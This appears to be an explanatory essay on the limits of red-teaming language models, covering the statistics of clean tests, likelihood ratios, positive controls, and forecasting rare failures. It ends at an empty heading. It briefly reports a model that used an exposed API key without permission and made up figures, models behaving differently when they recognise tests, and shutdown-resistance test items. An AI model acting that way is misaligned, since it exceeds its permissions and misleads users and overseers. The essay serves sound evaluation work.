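# Whether deployed AI models can be trusted without perfect red-teaming

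## Why testing cannot cover what a deployed model will meet

In red-teaming, people or other AI models deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully so that its developer can find and fix the faults. This has become a usual step before releasing large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. But nobody can list the failures that red-teamers missed.

A developer must use that incomplete list to decide whether to release a model, and a hospital or a bank must use it to decide whether to rely on one. All of them would like perfect red-teaming, a hypothetical search that would find every input or situation in which the model causes serious harm, but they will not get it. In a December 2026 post on how it measures whether its models behave as intended, OpenAI wrote of trying a model in every possible environment, "It is not possible to test this exhaustively".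 The company instead relies on proxies, which are tests and observations in narrower settings.

The practical question is what could justify trust in a model when the search for its failures is incomplete. Justified confidence is the degree of belief that the available evidence warrants in a stated safety claim. The claim that a model "is safe" is too vague for any evidence to support or refute. A usable claim specifies the harm, the rate, the deployment and the period. An example is that over the next three months, in a consumer chat product with its filters switched on, fewer than one conversation in ten million will give a user working instructions for making a nerve agent. If the same model runs behind a programming tool without those filters, the claim needs new evidence. Lowering the rate to one in a billion requires much more evidence. The hardest claim to support is that the harm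 will never happen, because only that claim requires a perfect search or something equivalent.

### The size of the search

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, different prompts of 20 tokens, which is about the length of an English sentence. A billion machines each testing a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^36 of them.

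Most of those strings are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10^20 sensible prompts. UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that users were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. At that rate, testing every sensible prompt would take about 110 million years. Attackers can also use gibberish, so testing only the sensible prompts would not be enough.

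Testing each prompt once would not be enough either. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) may look ineffective yet produce harmful output if repeated often enough.

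A 20-token prompt is a very small case. Real sessions run to thousands of tokens, and each turn depends on the ones before it. A model with tools also takes in web pages, emails and files, some of which don't yet exist when the model is tested. Developers also update their models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026. According to the company's documentation, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, resistance to jailbreaks had got worse, and the company had adjusted what the models refuse in response. Anyone who had tested the earlier model would have had to test again.

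No manufacturer tests a product under every condition it will meet, but test results for an AI model are harder to extend to similar cases. An engineer who loads a bridge with forty tonnes has also learnt something about how it will bear thirty. Prompts have no such ordering, and a model may refuse a request in one wording but grant it in another that any human reader would take to mean the same. Jailbreaks work for this reason. A tester who has tried a thousand wordings therefore knows less about the next one than they might expect.

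There are too many possible inputs to test them all, but that does not rule out a proof that covers every input. Mathematicians prove facts about all of the infinitely many whole numbers without checking them one by one. Proving a useful fact about a large language model would be difficult, though, and may not be possible.

### Small rates, large numbers

Even very rare failures that testing misses matter, because companies now run these models at a scale where such failures do occur. The harm rate is the share of interactions of a given kind in which the model does the harmful thing. At a harm rate of one in ten million, a billion answers a day would include 100 harmful ones, or 36,500 a year.

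A billion a day is now a modest assumption. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the same number on stage in September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). In mid-2025, about 700 million weekly users sent those 2.5 billion messages a day. If each user still writes as much, the total is now over four billion messages a day, and the same harm rate yields more than 400 failures daily. This leaves out the software that other companies build on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI said earlier in 2026 accounted for more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or over 21 trillion a day.

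Test sets are tiny by comparison. They typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones and colleagues note. If each interaction fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n interactions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in ten million and a test of 1,000 queries, that chance is about one in 10,000. The test would almost certainly come out clean, and the model would go on to fail some hundred times on its first day at a billion answers. (Jones and colleagues use a more general version, in which each query has its own probability of bringing out the behaviour. They multiply together the chances that each query passes off harmlessly and subtract the product from 1.)

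Failures in deployment are unlikely to be independent. They may cluster around a topic, a language or a news event, so that a model goes a month without failing and then fails thousands of people in an afternoon. The average failure rate is the same as if the failures were spread out, but a developer who expects them to arrive steadily could be badly surprised.

Whether 100 failures a day is tolerable depends on the failure. A hundred rude replies among a billion answers would trouble few people, but even one set of working instructions for a chemical weapon would be a catastrophe. People therefore need to know which harm a safety claim covers before they can say how much testing it needs.

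### Three gaps between test and deployment

Jones and colleagues distinguish the shortage of test queries from a difference in the kind of queries. A deployed model may receive a different mix of queries than the test contained, and those queries may be more likely to bring out failures. The distinction is useful because a larger test reduces the shortage but does not address the difference in kind if the extra queries resemble the old ones.

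Evaluators often get little time, which makes the shortage worse. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. An independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more, according to a voluntary standard for such work.

As use spreads, the inputs a deployed model receives differ more in kind from those it was tested on. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English. It also found that six months after signing up, people sent 50 per cent more messages a day and had tried twice as many distinct tasks. The doubling is weaker evidence than it seems because the count of tasks is cumulative and can only rise, whereas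 the number of daily messages can fall. A test set of English questions from first-time users would miss much of this use.

The larger change is in what the model can do. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, run continuously and act without waiting for a prompt. According to Mediasat, they can sign in to website accounts and pay for purchases with the user's permission, though the user confirms each payment. A test of chat answers can show whether a model gives bad advice about money, but it is weak evidence about how a program will act when it holds the user's passwords. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that expanding a test from the model to the system, and then to several agents together, adds new sources of variance at each step.

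A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Strictly speaking, this is a case of the gap in kind. A model given exactly the same input in a test and in deployment would respond with the same probabilities, so any change must come from a cue that differs, such as an implausible file or an obstacle that seems deliberate. Better models are better at picking up such cues, so a test that worked on one generation may mislead on the next. The direction of the error is also uncertain. In one of its studies, OpenAI found that models which reasoned a great deal about what the test was measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would fear.

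These gaps limit what a test can support. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR how hard it is to make results informative outside the tested setting. But he also said there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they don't do so to serve some long-term goal beyond it. Tests can support narrow claims like this one about current models.

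### Who picks the input, and who picks the action

Harm can come from misuse, in which a user does harm with the model's help, or from misalignment, in which the model acts against what its developers or users intend. Evidence about one is often poor evidence about the other.

An adversary who wants to misuse a model searches for a prompt that works, so the harm rate over ordinary traffic is close to irrelevant. Suppose a prompt gets instructions for a poison once in 1,000 tries on average. Someone who sends it 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting them at least once, and he can pass the prompt on to others. The claim that needs support is therefore how much skill, time and money a determined person would need to get harmful output from the model.

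A misaligned model can act badly even on an innocent request, because it chooses how to carry the request out. OpenAI disclosed several such cases in September 2026. In one, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, a user asked a routine question about earnings in a California county. The model found an exposed API key (a code that gives access to an online service) and used it without permission. When it failed to get the figures, it made some up and presented them as data from the source the user had asked for. A red-teamer looking for dangerous requests would have had no reason to try that question.

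The rate of misalignment in ordinary work is informative, but we can't estimate it from disclosures like OpenAI's. OpenAI itself cautioned that its reports describe individual instances and are not evidence of how often misalignment occurs, as The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) noted. Even with a good estimate of the rate, we still wouldn't know what the model might do in rare, high-stakes situations.

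For both kinds of harm, the bare model, which is the trained network on its own, must be distinguished from the system people use. The system includes the model, its instructions, its tools and permissions, the filters that block some answers, and the staff or software that watch for trouble. A model that will explain how to make a poison may be part of a system that stops the explanation from reaching anyone, while a model that is harmless in conversation may do damage once someone connects it to a company's servers. Evidence about either the model or the system therefore does not settle a claim about the other. OpenAI remarks in its December post that safeguards that block an action also limit what the company can learn about how the model would act without them.

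### Evidence short of a complete search

No search for failures can prove that a deployed model is safe, but several kinds of evidence could support that claim. Statistics can turn harmless test results into an upper limit on the harm rate, provided that the tested interactions resemble real ones. Forecasts use how close a model came to failing on its worst test inputs to predict failures that nobody has yet seen. Comparisons of tests with real use measure how similarly a model behaves in the two. Monitoring a deployed model catches failures under real conditions, but only once they have begun to happen. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, might reveal a tendency to cause harm that no test input has brought out. Proofs, and restrictions built into the system around the model, can rule out an action for every input, if someone can first write down exactly what the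 system must never do.

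## What a clean test result can prove

AdvBench is a widely used public set of 520 harmful requests. Suppose a developer sends all 520 to a model and the model refuses every one. Its harm rate on such requests might be zero, but a model that complied once in every 1,000 requests would also have a 59 per cent chance of passing. A clean result, meaning a test in which nobody observed harmful behaviour, only makes high harm rates implausible. With more trials, a clean result makes lower rates implausible too.

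### The rule of three

If each of n independent requests has probability p of causing harm, all n come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest harm rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the value of p that makes this probability 5 per cent. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is very nearly 0.05, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and they call this value of p a 95 per cent upper bound.

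If 520 trials produce no harmful answers, the exact 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 0.57 per cent, or one in 174. The developer therefore can't rule out about 5,700 harmful answers per million requests of that kind. Supporting the claim that fewer than one conversation in ten million will yield instructions for a nerve agent takes about 30 million clean conversations, and a bound of one in 100 million takes about 300 million.

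The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were above 0.57 per cent, a test of 520 requests would come out clean less than 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below 0.57 per cent, because that chance also depends on what we had reason to believe before the test.

The bound is also an average over requests like those in the test, so it is a poor guide to misuse by someone searching for a single prompt that works.

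### How far a clean result should change our minds

An upper bound excludes some rates but doesn't show how much more confident the developer should now be. That depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is safe. Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth.

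Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the ratio to determine which claims published benchmarks can support. The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company, and Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the central bound dates from 1983. Recalculating from the formulas reproduces the main figures, but one of the headline comparisons should be read more narrowly than Kaur reads it.

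Kaur compares an "unsafe" model with harm rate p_u to a "safe" one with a lower rate p_s. Kaur usually sets p_s to half of p_u because that is the improvement safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe after n clean trials is [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n.

For the 520 clean answers, if the two rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, the ratio is 0.07. Someone who began at even odds would now put the chance that the model is the unsafe one at about 7 per cent. If the rates are 0.1 per cent and 0.05 per cent, the ratio is 0.77. The same person would then lower their estimate only from 50 per cent to 44 per cent, because at these lower rates both models would probably have passed.

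The formula can be solved for the number of clean trials needed to shift the odds by a chosen amount. The safe model's harm rate is half the rate shown.

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

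Each time the harm becomes ten times rarer, the test must become ten times larger. The biggest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 items, enough for the whole top row and only one entry below it.

If a harm is rare enough, the required test is larger than anyone could run. Kaur assumes that 100,000 independent trials is the most that is feasible. On that assumption, a clean result can't halve the odds once the unsafe model's rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms rarer than that, Kaur advises developers to stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. The limit of 100,000 is a guess about budgets, and with ten million trials the threshold would drop to about one in seven million. Kaur also doesn't claim that any particular harm, such as help with chemical weapons, falls below the threshold, because nobody has good measurements of those rates.

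A developer can sometimes get past this limit by counting a more common event. If the scorers also flag borderline answers, the rate of flagged answers goes up and a test of ordinary size can measure it. But the result is then about borderline answers, and the developer needs a further argument to draw conclusions about serious failures. Forecasts beyond the sample have the same problem.

Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms, which is true only in a weak sense. In the top row of the table, the "safe" model still gives a harmful answer to one request in 200. That rate may be acceptable for rudeness but would be absurd for poison recipes. The model would also have only a 7 per cent chance of passing 520 requests without a failure. A test with no failures therefore favours a rate of 0.5 per cent over 1 per cent, but it fits a much lower rate better than either.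 In that case, it would be more natural to compare the unsafe model with a perfectly harmless one, which would roughly halve the numbers in the table.

Showing that a new model is better than the old one takes even more trials. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, a developer needs to test each model on about 3,700 prompts. With only the prompts in AdvBench, the chance is about 23 per cent.

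### When the test finds one failure

If exactly one of the n answers is harmful, the likelihood ratio is (p_u/p_s) × [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^(n−1). With 520 trials, p_u = 0.1 per cent and p_s = 0.05 per cent, one failure would raise the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 1.54. That is stronger evidence than a clean result, which would lower the odds by a factor of 1.30.

A clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the unsafe model's harm rate is about 0.13 per cent. This threshold is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so with 100,000 trials it is about 0.0007 per cent. A single failure is stronger evidence when the harm rate is below the threshold, and according to Kaur, a clean result is stronger when the rate is above it. At a harm rate of 1 per cent, Kaur calculates that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure.

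The arithmetic is right, but "outweighs" is misleading. At that rate the unsafe model would produce about five failures in 520 trials and the safe one between two and three. A single failure is fewer than we would expect from either model, and its likelihood ratio is 0.15, so, like a clean result, it is evidence that the model is the safe one. Kaur notes that a single failure begins to favour the safe model at twice the crossing rate. Only between about 0.13 and 0.27 per cent does a clean result favour the safe model more strongly than a single failure favours the unsafe one.

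For very rare harms, the ratio for one failure approaches 2, however large the test, because the two rates being compared differ only by a factor of two. One failure can be much stronger evidence when the rates are further apart. If a developer claims a harm rate of one in ten million and a test of 1,000 requests turns up one failure, that result is about 3,700 times more probable at a rate of one in 1,000 than at the claimed rate. A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the model is capable of the behaviour, and no number of clean trials can disprove that.

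### A good test treats safe and unsafe models differently

The trials so far have been fixed prompts from a list. The same ratio applies to skilled red-teamers, who adapt each attempt based on the last. Let q1 be the probability that a red-team campaign gets harmful output from an unsafe model, and q0 the same probability for a model we would regard as safe enough. If n separate campaigns all fail to get harmful output, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n.

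Kaur uses invented values to illustrate this. If a campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones, a single unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds that a model is unsafe ninefold. A list of fixed prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to do as much at a harm rate of 0.1 per cent. If the campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of safe ones, five unsuccessful campaigns cut the odds only 7.6-fold. If it succeeds equally often against both, its failure is no evidence that the model is safe. Red-teamers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work, but a high rate is compatible with all three cases because it doesn't show how much more often the campaign succeeds against unsafe models than against safe ones.

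This is good news for rare harms, because a developer who can't run a larger test may be able to run one that is better at finding them. It also makes it tempting to count every message as a separate trial, which Kaur regards as the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the method in their own favour. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each building on the reply to the one before, has run only one trial. If he was on the wrong track at message ten, he was probably still on it at message ninety. A second trial would require starting again with a different operator, or at least with nothing carried over.

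To estimate q1, the evaluator needs a positive control, a model known to have the fault. A developer might train a version of its model to help with poisons and have the red team test it without telling them which version they have. If 18 out of 20 campaigns succeed, the best estimate of q1 is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 68 to 99 per cent. With q0 at 10 per cent, one unsuccessful campaign against the real model would cut the odds that it has the fault ninefold if q1 is 90 per cent, but less than threefold if q1 is 68 per cent. Without a positive control, we couldn't say whether the campaign could find the fault at all. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the detection rate.

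A positive control can still flatter a test. If the real model recognises that it is being tested and the control doesn't, the campaign will find faults in the control that it would miss in the real model. The other probability, q0, is harder to measure, because the evaluator would need a model already known to be acceptable. Assuming a high value for q0 is the cautious choice, since it makes an unsuccessful campaign count for less. (The same ratio can weigh an audit that searches a model's internal activity for faults.)

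### How many trials a test really contains

Lists of prompts have a milder version of the problem with campaigns. Benchmarks often consist of a few dozen templates with varied wording, and a model that refuses one variant of a template will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound on the harm rate rises from 0.57 per cent to roughly 1.9 per cent. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide and recommends modelling the clustering itself where the exact bound matters.

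Failure counts are easy to get wrong. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported testing Claude 2 on 328 prompts, four of which drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Four in 328 gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent for the failure rate per prompt. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the report didn't say how many were harmful. Users receive responses, so the rate per response is the one that matters to them, and Kaur points out that readers can't calculate it from the published numbers.

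Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful prompts, with 9,089 real user queries. On a similarity score based on shared words, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real queries. This difference is unsurprising, since most people don't ask chatbots for harmful content, and it doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble what real attackers send. But it does mean that the 0.57 per cent bound can't be applied to ordinary traffic.

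### How much evidence is enough

Whether a tenfold shift in the odds is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from delaying a safe one. Release is the better choice when the odds after the test that the model is unsafe are no more than 1 to L. The likelihood ratio must therefore be at most 1/(L × prior odds), where the prior odds are the odds before the test.

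A regulator who thinks an unsafe release is a hundred times worse than a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, needs a ratio of 0.01. The last column of the table shows how many clean trials that takes: 915 for a harm rate of 1 per cent and 92,097 for 0.01 per cent. If the regulator had good reason to start from odds of one to nine, the requirement for a harm rate of 0.1 per cent would fall from 9,204 trials to 4,813.

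The size of the test grows slowly with the stakes. The number of trials depends on the logarithm of L, so raising L from a hundred to a million only triples it. A hundredfold fall in the harm rate multiplies the number of trials by a hundred, so catastrophic harms are hard to test for mainly because the tolerable rate is so low.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight-control software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure would have to be about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. By the rule of three, showing that the software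 meets the requirement would take three times as long, with no failures.

Butler and Finelli, the two NASA researchers, also considered ways around the problem. One was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. For six experimental programs, the extrapolation implied that finding just the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Another was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote of the outputs. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. When other researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli argued that checking for rare joint failures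 would take as much testing as the voting system was meant to avoid. A developer who multiplies a model's failure rate by its filter's also assumes that the two fail independently.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found that, for an observer with no useful prior knowledge, a program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. After a thousand clean hours, that observer can give the program even odds of lasting another thousand, but has little reason to expect it to last another million.

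Unlike flight computers, language models can be tested much faster than a single user uses them. Butler and Finelli accepted that a system which takes one input a month might be testable to their standard in 16 days, if each test took a tenth of a second. This exception didn't apply to flight computers, which take ten inputs a second. But a company that answers some four billion chat messages a day could produce 300 million test answers with about two hours' worth of its computing capacity.

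The difficulty is then writing 300 million realistic, independent requests and judging the answers. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce about 30,000 false alarms for someone to check. A grader that misses half of the harmful answers would double the true upper bound. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) likewise observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that, for software in general, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, and the main doubt had shifted to whether the simulation and the judge of its results could be trusted. They also complained that readers had credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

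### Letting earlier evidence count

If testing alone can't support a very strong claim, the rest of the support has to come from evidence that predates the test. In one example from Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program has a 50 per cent chance of running for a million hours without failing. The assessor must already have put that chance at about 46 per cent before the test, because the 1,000 hours raise it by only about four points.

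*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out when earlier evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed, using self-driving cars as an example. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A car needs 275 million miles without a death, by the rule of three, to show at 95 per cent confidence that it is no worse. Zhao and colleagues then supposed that engineers had aimed for a car a hundred times safer than a human driver, and asked how confident an assessor was, before any road test, that they had succeeded. If the assessor was 90 per cent confident, the car would need only 69 million miles without a death, but at 10 per cent it would need 476 million, more than the 275 million required when the earlier evidence is ignored.

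These figures again come from the likelihood ratio. Someone who starts out 90 per cent confident that the car meets its engineering target needs the road test to cut the odds against that by a factor of about two, and someone who starts out 10 per cent confident needs a factor of about 170. To be cautious, Zhao and colleagues assumed that if the engineers had missed their target, the car was only just worse than a human driver, which is the hardest case for a road test to detect. Under their method, an assessor whose only prior belief concerns the engineering target can never conclude that the car is safer than the target, however many miles it drives.

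Their analysis of updates is directly relevant to AI models, which developers revise every few months. Suppose the first version of the car has driven its 69 million clean miles and the company releases a second. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident, it needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, and at 80 per cent confidence it needs about 170 million.

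The method used here is conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and then calculate the worst conclusion consistent with them. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) give a general solution for predicting future failure-free operation and warn that an assumption that is cautious for one question may not be cautious for another.

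Even with a cautious prior, the trials still need to be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that ignoring even slight correlation between tests can, in the worst case, make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when the earlier evidence is weak and the tests may be correlated, a long enough clean run can reduce a cautious assessor's confidence. This can happen because a very long clean run may mean that the tests keep repeating one another.

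Records of past failures also need to include the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. They found that a log which only counts failures can lead to claims that are far too optimistic, even when the assessor tries to allow for the missing detail. A red-team log that marks answers only as "harmful" or "harmless" could lead to similar overoptimism.

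A figure like 90 per cent still needs a justification. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. A developer of language models might instead point to its record with earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini considered that argument and showed that, starting from ignorance, the probability of success in the next project after n successes in n projects is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten safe models in a row would therefore justify about 92 per cent for the eleventh. But this holds only if the eleventh resembles the other ten, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

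## Estimating failures that testing has not shown

A test that records only whether each answer was harmful discards the evidence of how close the model came to failing. Suppose a model would comply with one dangerous request once in a million attempts, on average, and with another once in a thousand. A tester who sends each request once will almost certainly record two refusals, so the results won't show the difference in risk.

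When a test finds no failures, testers can still measure these near misses and use them to forecast failures in a larger deployment. For misuse, where attackers search for a prompt that works, testers can also measure how much time and skill it takes to get past the safeguards.

### From near misses to a forecast

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, define a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that it produces a particular harmful behaviour. Their method starts with test queries from the same source as those the model will receive in use. The tester sends each query many times and estimates p as the share of answers that are harmful.

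The tester then converts p to a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p, from −2.63 at one in a million to −1.93 at one in a thousand. Every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, whereas extrapolating p or its logarithm could produce a probability above 1.

The forecast uses only the ten highest scores. For each, the tester estimates S, the share of all queries that would score higher. In a test of 1,000 queries, S is about one in 1,000 for the highest score, two in 1,000 for the next, and so on. The tester plots log S against the score and fits a straight line, log S = a × score + b. The slope a is negative because fewer queries exceed a higher score.

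Let Q be the score that only one query in n exceeds. At that score S is 1/n, so log(1/n) = aQ + b. Solving for Q gives the forecast Q = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability as p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

Suppose the worst query in 100 has p = 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has p = 10^−3. (A real forecast would use ten points, but two are enough to fix a line.) The score has risen by 0.69, which is log 2, so ten times as many queries have halved −log p. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase halves it again, and the exponent goes from −6 to −3, then to −1.5 and −0.75. The worst query in 10,000 therefore has a p of about 0.03, and the worst in 100,000 about 0.18. Someone who sent each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failure, but someone who sent 100,000 such queries would more likely than not see at least one. (Jones and colleagues print the solution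 with a minus sign before b. This appears to be a slip, since in this example it would give 0.999 for the worst query in 10,000.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel distribution, log S becomes a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues justify choosing this pattern by a loose analogy with the way language models improve with more training, so the case for it depends mainly on whether the forecasts come true.

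### How accurate the forecasts were

To find out, Jones and colleagues had a language model write queries seeking dangerous information about chemical or biological substances, 100,000 for each of 19 topics. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the results for larger sets, usually of 10,000 to 90,000. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, which amounts to assuming that −log p is log-normal, and extrapolated from that. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

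| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line did better than the baseline on every measure. It also underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for the baseline. Underestimates matter because they give developers false reassurance.

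Even so, an error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the test size from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

Most of these results concern a proxy for harm. The researchers usually calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence containing the information. This takes a single run of the model rather than thousands of sampled answers, but it ignores every other wording. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and checked them for a key term. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, and the forecasts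 were right three-quarters of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50 per cent. The error was smaller partly because a probability estimated from a few hundred answers can't be as tiny as one calculated for a single sentence, which leaves less room for huge errors.

Jones and colleagues also tested the method on misalignment. They generated 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that fit a model to a particular job, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions with one bad option, such as resisting being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the baseline. A developer would most want a forecast when no prompt in the test has made the model favour the bad option. In those cases the method had a smaller advantage, with an error of 0.14 against 0.18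 for the baseline. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what it does in open-ended work.

The researchers never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, because they needed to know the true answer to check each forecast. Going from 1,000 test queries to the four billion messages a day that ChatGPT may now receive would require forecasting more than six orders of magnitude beyond the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to that scale, but nobody can check this before deployment.

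The method also assumes that attackers don't adapt. In the experiments, every query came from a fixed source, regardless of the model's earlier answers. A real attacker who gets a promising answer will follow up on it, and their later queries will be unlike any in the test.

### When deployment contains a rare kind of query

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts labelled as toxic. For each prompt, they measured the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a set of 2,050, about eight times as many.

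Jones and colleagues had found the opposite tendency, with most forecasts too high. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis of the errors can explain both results. When the line is fitted to only ten points, random variation in the top scores tends to make the forecast too high. If the true relationship is curved, the forecast can be too high or too low. If deployment contains a rare kind of query that the test lacks, the forecast will tend to be too low.

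Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with one dangerous prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, so the line would describe only the other prompts. This may be why the early results were encouraging, since a hundred thousand queries that one model wrote from one set of instructions are probably much alike, whereas real users differ in ways that a small sample misses.

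If a model's behaviour on common queries is a poor guide to its behaviour on rare ones, a better extrapolation method won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small part and a large part, use the small part to forecast the worst scores in the large part, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. To stop the model from becoming more predictable by becoming more dangerous, they allow only adjustments that lower a task's risk score.

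In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error on new tasks about 60-fold. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk did. In a simple simulated world with rare traps, the error fell 14-fold. Both are toy settings, and the training can work only on the kinds of task in its large set. Developers can't include a kind of query in either set if they don't know it exists.

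### Measuring very small probabilities

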